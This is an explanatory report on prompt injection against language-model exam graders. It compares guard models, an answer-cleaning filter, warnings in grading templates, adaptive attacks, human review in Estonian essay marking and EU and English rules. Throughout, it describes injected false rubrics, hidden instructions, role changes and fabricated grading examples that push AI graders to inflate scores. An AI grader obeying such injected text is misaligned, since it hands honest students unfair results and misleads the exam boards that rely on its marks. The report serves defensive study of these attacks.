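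If a school lets students ask a chatbot why they lost marks, a student can try different arguments over many turns and read a written reply to each. The student is also a user, and the chatbot has to follow some of a user's instructions, so the rule about the answer field no longer covers everything the student writes. If the chatbot has the rubric and reference answer in its prompt, it can reveal them in a single reply. If it can also change the recorded mark, the student can try to make it do so, even after the exam. The school can avoid this last risk by giving the chatbot no means of changing marks.

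## Defences in the template and around the grader

Most schools can't retrain the model they use as a grader, but they can screen or clean an answer before the grader reads it, add warnings to the grading template, and check the grader's output before recording a score.

### Guard models

A *guard model* is a separate model that checks a submission, or the grader's output, for injected instructions. In the June 2026 study, Li and colleagues tried several existing guard models without training them further. One, PIGuard, is a classifier that labels whether a text contains an injection. Another, OSS-Guard, is a 20-billion-parameter language model that follows a written policy describing what to look for.

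*Recall* is the share of injected answers that a guard flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged answers that contain injected text. The table gives averages over five graders and four subjects.

| Injected text | PIGuard recall | PIGuard precision | OSS-Guard recall | OSS-Guard precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten texts | 93.9% | 99.6% | 95.8% | 98.3% |
| Refined text | 88.0% | 99.5% | 6.5% | 73.9% |
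| Fabricated grading examples | 78.1% | 98.5% | 3.3% | 37.2% |

OSS-Guard was slightly better than PIGuard at finding the handwritten texts but missed nearly everything else. Li and colleagues point out that the handwritten texts follow familiar patterns, while the fabricated examples look quite unlike the injections developers usually train guards on. Under a second policy, OSS-Guard found between 22% and 63% of the refined texts in the GPT-5-mini tests, up from at most 4%, but its recall on handwritten texts in one subject fell from 100% to 6%. Llama Guard, which Meta designed to screen conversations for harmful content, found none of the injected texts.

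PIGuard's detection rate varied widely between subjects, which its averages don't show. It caught about 96% of the fabricated examples in chemistry answers but only about 51% in earth science. It caught only about 75% of the handwritten texts in essays, but all of them in other subjects. Perhaps a short instruction is harder to detect in a long text, but the study doesn't test this.

### False alarms when few students cheat

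A guard that looks precise in a study can raise many false alarms in an exam, because a much smaller share of exam answers will contain injected text. For the handwritten texts, Li and colleagues used about as many clean answers as injected ones. We can tell because Llama Guard, which flagged nothing, was right about 50% of the time. With equal numbers, the share of clean answers that a guard wrongly flags is

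False-alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For PIGuard, this is 0.939 × 0.004 / 0.996, or about 0.38%. The table applies these figures to an exam with 10,000 answers.

| Share of answers with injected text | Injected answers flagged | Injected answers missed | Honest answers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 470 | 30 | 36 | 93% |
| 1% | 94 | 6 | 37 | 72% |
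| 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 38 | 20% |

If 1% of the answers contain injected text, more than a quarter of the flagged students are innocent. If 0.1% do, four in five are. The guard works equally well in every row, and only the share of dishonest students changes. A flag therefore justifies having a person review the answer, but it is weak grounds for a zero.

The false-alarm rate also depends on the subject. In the GPT-5-mini tests, PIGuard raised almost no false alarms in chemistry or earth science, but on the artificial intelligence questions its precision was 98.6% with perfect recall, which implies a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. If 100 of 10,000 such answers were injected, it would flag about 141 honest answers along with the 100 injected ones.

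Answers about artificial intelligence probably contain more of the words that guards associate with attacks than other answers do. *InjecGuard* (2024), the paper behind PIGuard, finds such words by comparing how often they appear in malicious and harmless texts, then uses language models to write harmless sentences containing them. Some of these sentences form a test set called NotInject, and others help train the guard not to treat a suspicious word as proof of an attack.

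Other guards do worse on this test. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of the harmless texts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. WildGuard flagged 2.7% of the texts with three trigger words, and Qwen3Guard flagged 3.5%. The paper's own guard, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none.

NotInject sentences aren't exam answers, some of which are harder for a guard to classify, such as the commands in a Linux exam. An essay on prompt injection may quote a real injected instruction, and a guard can only tell the quotation from an attack by using the question and the surrounding text. A school can easily estimate its own false-alarm rate by running the guard on answers from the years before it graded with a language model, when students had no reason to inject instructions.

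### A filter that rewrites the answer

A school can try to remove the injected text from a suspicious answer and grade what remains, instead of rejecting the answer. SteadyEval, the system that Anghel and colleagues tested on 428 student–question pairs, does this with a filter. The filter uses the same Mistral model as the grader, plus a small set of extra weights trained with LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights unchanged. It receives the question, the rubric and the student's raw answer, and outputs only a cleaned answer, which the grader scores with its usual template.

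To train the filter, Anghel and colleagues built 500 groups of five texts, each containing one clean answer and four copies with different kinds of injected text. The correct output for all five is the clean answer, so the filter learns to reproduce the student's content and leave out the injected text. They trained on 450 groups and used the other 50 to choose the final version. They did not use human marks in the training.

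An attack again counts as successful if it adds at least 2 points on the 1-to-10 scale.

| Injected text | Success rate with the filter | Change due to the filter, in percentage points | Average score change with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| False rubric | 27.0% | −26.9 | −0.39 points |
| Hidden instruction | 31.1% | −13.1 | 0.00 points |
| Direct order | 35.9% | −5.6 | +0.18 points |
| New role for the grader | 34.7% | +1.5 | +0.02 points |

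Over all four attacks, the average gain fell from 1.23 points to −0.05. This average overstates the defence's success because it combines a loss of 0.86 points in machine learning with a gain of 0.82 in networking. The success rates also remain high for an attack with no average effect, because many scores rose by 2 points or more while many others fell.

The filter removed the attacker's average advantage but didn't make the grades stable. The gap between the highest and lowest scores for the five versions of an answer averaged about 4.2 points with or without the filter. It shrank from 4.9 to 3.6 points in machine learning and grew from 3.8 to 4.5 in networking. The grader always chooses the most probable next token, so it would have given all five versions the same score if the filter had restored every answer exactly.

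This protection made grading less accurate for honest students in the networking exam. On clean answers, the filter raised the grader's average error against the human scores from 2.59 to 3.27 points in networking, though it lowered the error from 2.81 to 2.25 in machine learning. The filtered system scored clean networking answers 2.21 points below the average of a panel of two human raters and the unfiltered grader, and clean machine learning answers 0.76 points below. Anghel and colleagues explain that networking answers are often short and depend on exact protocol names, abbreviations and fragments that look like commands. If the filter drops or rephrases one of these, the student can lose a point.

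The paper also reports that filtering raised the scores of clean answers, by an average of 0.62 points in networking and 1.84 in machine learning. These increases are hard to reconcile with its other figures. The networking increase would require the unfiltered grader to mark more than 4 points below the human raters, but its average error is only 2.59 points. Decreases of the same size would fit the other figures in both courses, so the paper may have reversed the signs.

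The test was also easier than a real exam. Anghel and colleagues trained and tested the filter on answers from the same two exams, with the same four kinds of injected text and no separate test set. A program without a language model could have deleted the three kinds labelled as attacks. The results don't show how the filter would handle unlabelled text of a new kind. The filter is also a language model that reads the injected text, so a student might be able to instruct it too.

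Anghel and colleagues suggest filtering only the answers that look like attacks, which would spare most honest students. They also recommend checking what the filter removes, because non-native speakers and students who write informally may use phrases that resemble instructions.

### Warnings in the template

A *preventive instruction* is a sentence in the grading template telling the grader to treat the answer as data. Li and colleagues tested three, both separately and together. A *trust boundary* before the student's answer marks where the answer starts and ends and tells the grader to treat everything inside as untrusted. A content check after the answer lists common tricks, such as false rubrics and invented scores, and tells the grader to disregard them. A final reminder at the end of the template tells the grader to use only the official rubric and the valid scores.

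With these instructions, scores on answers without injected text changed by less than 1% on average, which is surprisingly small for a grader whose scores vary from run to run. On a 0-to-3 scale, 1% is 0.03 points. Each answer was graded five times, so a one-point change in one grading moves the answer's average by 0.2 points. At most about 15% of the answers can therefore have changed by 0.2 points or more.

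The table compares success rates with preventive instructions and with PIGuard.

| Grader | Handwritten: instructions | Handwritten: PIGuard | Refined: instructions | Refined: PIGuard | Fabricated examples: instructions | Fabricated examples: PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 0.8% | 4% | 0.5% | 40% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% | 22% | 18% | 17% | 56% | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 6% | 41% | 3% | 73% | 15% |
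| Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 7% | 20% | 11% | 73% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23% | 4% | 26% | 6% | 84% | 17% |

Li and colleagues report that attacks still succeeded more than 30% of the time against most graders despite the defensive instructions. The average success rate across the three attacks in the table was 44% to 63% for every grader except Claude. The instructions helped Qwen considerably against the handwritten attack texts but barely changed how often fabricated examples succeeded against it. Llama raised its score for 95% of the answers with handwritten texts, compared with 100% without the instructions.

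For GPT-5-mini, the refined text succeeded more often with the instructions (41%) than without them (23% to 31%, depending on the subject). But the instructions probably didn't help the attacker. Many of this grader's gains were tiny, so random variation could account for part of the difference.

PIGuard did better in every column, but the comparison favours it because when it flagged an answer, Li and colleagues gave that answer its score from before the attack. A school doesn't have that score, so it would have to remove the injected text and grade the answer again, or ask a person to mark it. The calculation also has no penalty for wrongly flagging honest answers.

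Gemini's 22% attack success rate for handwritten texts doesn't fit the study's other results. If flagged answers recover their original scores, an attack can succeed only when PIGuard misses it. PIGuard missed none of these texts in three subjects and 23% of them in essays, so the average success rate across the four subjects should be at most about 6%.

A school could use both PIGuard and a warning in the template, since the warning takes almost no effort to add. Li and colleagues don't report how the two perform together. The combination may help least against fabricated examples, which PIGuard often misses and which often succeed even when the template contains a warning.

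### What attention can explain

Li and colleagues tried to find out why position matters by measuring *attention* in Qwen3-4B. Attention weights are how much a language model draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one. The researchers averaged these weights over the whole model for each sentence in the prompt.

Without a defence, a handwritten injection received more attention than the rubric. The trust boundary reduced attention to the injected text by 54.5%, compared with about 28% for the content check and 32% for the final reminder. The final reminder received the most attention of the three defences, so a warning that attracts more attention doesn't necessarily suppress the injected text more.

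Li and colleagues attribute the boundary's advantage to its position and wording, because the instructions for handling the answer come before the answer. This fits how these models work, since a warning that comes after the answer can't change how the model represented the answer's tokens, although it can still affect the score.

Attention is weak evidence of cause. It shows where a model draws information from but not what it does with that information, and a model may need to attend to a suspicious sentence to reject it. Averaging attention over the whole model can also hide a small part that determines the score.

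Attention weights for each token sum to 1, so adding any text to the prompt takes some attention away from the rest. Inserting a harmless paragraph of the same length would show how much of the reduction comes from this dilution. The three warnings also differ in wording, not just position. Putting the same warning in each of the three places in turn and comparing the scores would be a better test, and the result would be more useful to schools than attention measurements.

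### Separate criteria and quoted evidence

Judging each criterion separately might make it harder for one injected sentence to raise the whole score. *Autorubric* (2026) asks a model to judge each criterion independently and lets it reply that there isn't enough evidence to decide. The verifier in *RubricArmor* also receives a single criterion. Its prompt tells the model to judge the actual answer rather than the answer's claims about itself, to treat any instructions in the answer as content to evaluate, and to give a reason before the verdict.

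Grading each criterion separately isn't enough to stop an injected instruction. In the Estonian test by Karjus and colleagues, GPT-4.1 did this and explained its reasoning before each score, but the injected sentence still raised every essay's total.

Another approach is to require evidence for each decision. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) turns a rubric into a fixed checklist before grading starts. Each item has a rule about what counts as evidence, and the grader uses the same checklist for every essay. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes a similar system that must cite evidence for every scoring decision so that an outsider can check it. Locking the rubric prevents changes to the stored criteria, but a student's false rubric can influence the model without changing them.

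Quotations are more promising because software can check that they appear in the student's answer. In the puddle example, the second point requires the idea that particles gain enough energy to leave the liquid. If the student never mentioned particles, a grader that follows an injected order to give full marks has nothing relevant to quote. Someone who writes a universal injection doesn't know the question, so they can't easily supply the missing phrase. However, the grader could quote an irrelevant passage or the injected text, which is also part of the answer, so someone or something else still has to judge whether the quotation earns the point.

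*AutoSCORE* shows a possible drawback of stronger separation. If its second call couldn't see the student's original text, injected text could affect the score only by getting through the extraction. But the second call also uses the original to correct extraction errors, which are common. In a check of 258 science answers, the extraction correctly identified whether there was a valid conclusion 90% of the time, but correctly counted the improvements to the experiment's design only 72% of the time. None of these papers reports a test of how well quoted evidence protects a grader against injected instructions.

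### Checking the grader's stated reasons

A guard model can read the grader's explanation before the software releases the score. Li and colleagues added this check because the grader's explanations often mentioned updated instructions when an attack had succeeded. They don't report how much the check contributes on its own. It may also work less well against new attacks, since they designed it after reading explanations from earlier successful ones.

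A grader influenced by fabricated examples may praise a weak answer without mentioning an instruction. An attacker can also try to prevent such mentions, as Milani and colleagues did when they revised their hidden text. If the grader returns only a number, there is no explanation to check.

Software can check a model's output very effectively when it has an exact target to search for. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from a model under nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary code that searched each reply for the secrets stopped all 15,000 attacks against it. Code can't check a grader's scores this way, because an undeserved 3 looks the same as a deserved one.

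### Training models to ignore injected instructions

Developers can also train the grading model to resist injected instructions. MetaSecAlign, for example, is a model trained to prefer replies that follow the legitimate instruction over those that follow an injected one. Li and colleagues did not test this kind of training, so its effect on grading is unknown.

Training has not solved the problem in tests on software agents. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that some of the strongest defences against fixed attacks, including MetaSecAlign and PIGuard, failed up to 50% of the time when attackers adapted to them. The paper argues that this kind of training remains fragile when its examples don't cover enough attack strategies. Fabricated grading examples could be one of the strategies left out.

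### Attackers who adapt to the defence

An *adaptive attack* changes in response to the defence it faces. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that testing only against a fixed list of known attacks can make a defence look much stronger than it is. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two studies in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against eight published defences, and more than 90% of the time against twelve.

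In the tests on agents that included PIGuard and MetaSecAlign, the average attack success rate against Qwen3-4B rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones, while the rate against Llama-3.1-8B rose by 11.5 percentage points. Li and colleagues used both models as graders, but agents do different work, so these figures can't simply be added to the grading results.

*PromptArmor* (2025) uses a separate language model to find and remove injected text. It reports consistently low error rates against an attacker that generated new texts in response to the defence. The defence was tested on agents, against one attack method, so other methods might work better. *PISmith* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking model from its successes and failures. It tests seven defences on Qwen3-4B, including a warning before untrusted text, a reminder after it, and PIGuard.

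| Defence | Tested on a grader | Tested against attackers who adapt to it |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive instructions | Yes | Only outside grading |
| PIGuard | Yes | Only outside grading |
| SteadyEval's filter | Yes, on the exams used for training | No |
| PromptArmor | No | Yes, by its developers, on agents |
| Check of the grader's reasons | Yes, with no separate result | No |
| Quoted evidence for each criterion | For accuracy, not for injected text | No |
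| MetaSecAlign | No | Yes, on agents |

No published study has tested any defence in the table against an adaptive attacker in grading. Even the refined text in the June 2026 study came from a search against Gemini, apparently with no defence in place.

More attempts help an attacker even against the best models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most resistant model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, withstood 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it up to 150 times, but only 66% at the maximum budget. The results for fixed texts may therefore better reflect what a candidate who submits once could achieve, while the adaptive results are more relevant to a homework platform that allows unlimited resubmissions. The adaptive results also matter if a student can test attacks beforehand against PIGuard, which anyone can download.

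## Human review of machine-assigned scores

A person can read an essay containing an instruction to award full marks and still give it the mark it deserves. Having people mark every essay afresh protects an exam far more than having them approve scores on a screen. Estonia's school-leaving essay is a useful case because the exam already has a procedure for disagreement between markers, and Karjus and colleagues have proposed ways of adding a model to it.

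### Two blind markers

Estonia's Education and Youth Board, a government agency, runs the upper secondary exam. Two markers score each essay blind, and the candidate receives the average unless the scores differ by more than 30%, in which case a third marker reads the essay. The share of essays that needed a third reading rose from 5.5% in 2023 to 8.5% in 2024. Ten essays needed a fourth reading in 2023, and seven did in 2024.

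To see how a model would fit into the marking, Karjus and colleagues used 781 year 9 essays and 764 year 12 essays from a 2024 trial exam, each marked by two people. The table compares the models' totals, out of 27, with the average of the two human totals.

| Year | Model | Average difference from human score | Average size of error | Totals within the human range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.66 | 4.24 | 46% |
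| 9 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.11 | 2.95 | 61% |
| 9 | GPT-4.1 | +1.71 | 2.94 | 64% |
| 9 | GPT-4o | +0.46 | 2.66 | 67% |
| 9 | o4-mini | 0.00 | 2.68 | 68% |
| 12 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.73 | 3.35 | 55% |
| 12 | GPT-4.1 | +4.68 | 4.97 | 36% |
| 12 | GPT-4.1, told to be stricter | +4.27 | 4.69 | 39% |

Karjus and colleagues conclude that the models always stayed within the human range, but between 32% and 64% of the totals in their own results fall outside it. The range is also generous, because it runs from the sum of the lower human scores on each criterion to the sum of the higher ones. If one marker gives 3 and 1 on two criteria and the other gives 1 and 3, both totals are 4, yet any total from 2 to 6 counts as within range.

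Nearly all of GPT-4.1's year 12 errors were on the lenient side. An exam board could correct much of this by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, which seems more promising than asking the model to be strict. All these models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

### A model as one of the two markers

In one arrangement that Karjus and colleagues propose, a model replaces one of the two markers and a human moderator settles large disagreements. In another, the model scores everything first, and people concentrate on borderline essays, essays with high disagreement and anomalies such as injected text. In both, people keep the final decision. They also write the rubric and mark a set of essays used to choose the model.

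The authors expect that a person in the loop would probably catch injected instructions, but they didn't test this, and their figures give a reason to doubt it for the first arrangement. If the 30% threshold refers to the full 27-point scale, the two scores must differ by more than 8.1 points before anyone else reads the essay. In their test on year 9 essays, injections raised the model's score by an average of 6.43 points. If the model and the human marker would otherwise have agreed, a gain of that size would be too small to trigger another reading, and the candidate would keep half of it, about 3.2 points, when the board averaged the two scores.

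GPT-4.1's usual leniency would widen the gap to about 8.1 points, right at the threshold. If a board corrected for this leniency, scores for honest essays would be more accurate, but a typical injection would be harder to notice. Lowering the threshold would catch more injected essays but would also send more honest candidates' essays to a third reader.

The second arrangement depends on how the board picks essays for people to read. An essay with injected instructions and a confident, high score may be neither borderline nor a source of disagreement between models. If no person reads it, the machine's score is final.

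### Why repeated runs don't help much

A board can also ask the same model to grade an answer several times and send the answer to a person if the runs disagree. Deng and colleagues tested this with their ten gradings of each short science answer, varying the required agreement from at least six runs to all ten. *Coverage* is the share of answers that the model still grades, and accuracy is measured only on those answers.

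| Labels | Coverage, loosest rule | Accuracy, loosest rule | Coverage, strictest rule | Accuracy, strictest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 98.2% | 77.4% | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Five | 92.8% | 59.3% | 54% | 64.1% |

Disagreement picks out difficult answers. With two labels, the stricter rule sends another 126 of every 1,000 answers to a person, and the percentages imply that the model was right on only about 52% of them, little better than chance. But the model's unanimous label is wrong for about 162 of the 856 answers that are not sent to a person. With five labels, people have to mark 460 of every 1,000 answers, and about 194 of the remaining 540 still have the wrong label.

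Agreement between repeated grading runs is poor evidence against injection. The runs differ only because the model picks its words partly at random. Repeating them averages out that randomness, but the model reads the same injected instruction each time, so the scores all shift in the same direction.

A successful injection may increase agreement between runs. If a model gives its most likely score with probability p on each run, all ten runs give it with probability p¹⁰. For a borderline answer without an injection, with p = 0.7, this is about 3%, so the answer almost certainly goes to a person. If injected text makes full marks 99% likely on each run, all ten runs give full marks about 90% of the time, and the software then accepts the score. Deng and colleagues tested voting and attacks separately, so they don't report how often the runs agreed on an attacked answer.

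A second opinion is more useful if it comes from a scorer that the student can't instruct in the same way, such as a person or an older statistical scorer. Karjus and colleagues trained some statistical scorers on human marks, using 108 measurable features such as word length and the number of spell-checker corrections. These matched or beat the language models on the five criteria for language and presentation, although they had the advantage of predicting fractions of a point. A large gap between the two kinds of scorer on those criteria would be a reason for a person to read the essay. The statistical scorers don't assess argument or use of sources, so they can't replace a human reader.

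### Three ways to use human markers

Suppose 10,000 candidates each write an essay, 100 of them add injected text that raises the machine's score, and a person who marks an essay without seeing that score gives it the mark it deserves. Suppose also that 40 of the 100 gains are large enough to trigger another reading, and that ordinary disagreement triggers one for 8% of the honest essays, close to Estonia's rate in 2024. These numbers are illustrative.

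| Arrangement | Human readings | Injected essays corrected | Injected essays that keep a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine sets the scores, and people mark a random 5% | 500 | 5 | 95, in full |
| A person and the machine each mark every essay, the board averages the scores, and another person reads those with large gaps | 10,832 | 40 | 60, by half |
| A person marks every essay, and only that score counts | 10,000 | 100 | 0 |

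The random audit corrects few scores, but it can show whether there is a problem without much reviewing. It has a 99% chance of including at least one of the 100 injected essays. If there were only ten, the chance would fall to 40%. An audit that found five cases in 500 would suggest a rate of about 1% in the whole exam, though anything from 0.3% to 2.3% would be plausible.

Once the board finds an injected text in one essay, it can search all 10,000 essays for the same wording, because candidates who share such a text will often submit the same words. A simple search would miss candidates who rephrase the text.

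A board could use part of its audit to check essays that the machine gave full marks. In the year 12 trial, seven of 764 essays received the maximum of 27 in one set of human marks and two did in the other, so a machine score of 27 is worth checking. This works less well for short answers worth three points, because many honest students get full marks on them. It also misses essays whose injected instructions raise the score but leave it below the maximum.

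A person has to score each essay before anyone can check for a large gap between the human and machine scores. In the example, this method needs more human readings than having one person set every score, but only about half as many as Estonia's present system of two human markers. Only 40 of the 832 third readings are of essays with injected instructions, so a large gap by itself is not evidence of cheating.

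The third arrangement removes the attacker's gain but leaves each candidate dependent on one marker, who may be careless or unusually severe. A board can reduce that risk by using the machine's score only to decide which essays get another human reading. In the example, this takes the same 10,832 readings as the averaging system. The 60 injected essays below the threshold gain nothing, because only human scores count towards the mark. The machine still helps find human mistakes, but it can't even out small differences between markers as a second human score would.

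All of this assumes that people mark before they see the machine's score. A reviewer who has to approve or change a 24 may look for reasons to agree, especially with hundreds of essays left to read. Such a reviewer would probably correct fewer than 100 of the injected essays, but none of the studies of injected text in grading measures how many.

### What the reviewer can see

People can easily notice a visible sentence addressed to the grader. If the student hides the text, a reviewer who sees only the rendered page may find nothing wrong with it. A reviewer looking for suspicious passages will then miss the attack, but one who marks the essay from scratch will still give it an appropriate score because they can't see the hidden text.

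The second reviewer may then not know why the machine's score was so much higher, and might attribute the difference to ordinary error. When the two scores are far apart, the board should therefore show the moderator the exact text the model received, next to the page itself, ideally after the moderator has chosen a score.

### Appeals

Estonian candidates made 69 appeals in 2023, and 51% led to a higher score. In 2024, about 1.3% of candidates made 96 appeals, and 60% succeeded. These results are good evidence that human markers sometimes give scores that are too low. The success rates are not estimates of the overall error rate, because candidates with a strong case are more likely to appeal.

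Candidates don't challenge marks that are too high, so appeals can't show how many such marks there are, whether injected text or luck raised them. A board that replaced its markers with a lenient model might see appeals fall and take this as a sign of better marking. GPT-4.1's year 12 scores were nearly 5 points too high on average, which could easily reduce appeals.

Machine marking may also make legitimate appeals harder to handle. Ian Bauckham, head of England's exam regulator, Ofqual, told MPs that students should be able to ask why they received a particular mark, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). He warned that the appeals system would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker.

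### What the law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), usually called the AI Act, classifies systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes, including exam graders, as high-risk. *Recital 56*, part of the Act's preamble, mentions them together with systems that determine admission to education. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and Article 15 covers their accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Injected instructions are relevant to both articles because they could manipulate a grader without its overseers noticing.

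These duties don't apply to exam-grading systems yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, moved their start to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review notes that they were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market or in use before the new date generally fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly after that date. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, which would matter to a government exam board like Estonia's.

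Karjus and colleagues interpret the Act as ruling out fully automated grading of high-stakes exams without meaningful human control. It is arguable whether a general duty of oversight requires a person to read every essay or allows them to supervise the system and check a sample. In the example above, reading every essay would remove the score gains from all 100 injected essays, while checking a sample would remove them from only five.

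In England, the regulator Ofqual (2026) says that using AI as the sole means of awarding marks does not comply with its regulations, which require human judgement in marking decisions. It also cites the potential for bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. Ofqual updated its policy paper on AI in July 2026 but described its approach as unchanged, according to *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from BATOD, an association for teachers of deaf children.

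Ofqual sees a role for AI in checking human markers. Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework* reports that Bauckham told MPs it could detect unexpected patterns in examiners' marking. That use resembles the arrangement in which a machine's score can prompt another reading but never counts towards the mark. The ban on AI as sole marker doesn't by itself settle whether an English exam board could average a machine's score with a person's. Averaging would preserve part of any score increase caused by injected instructions.
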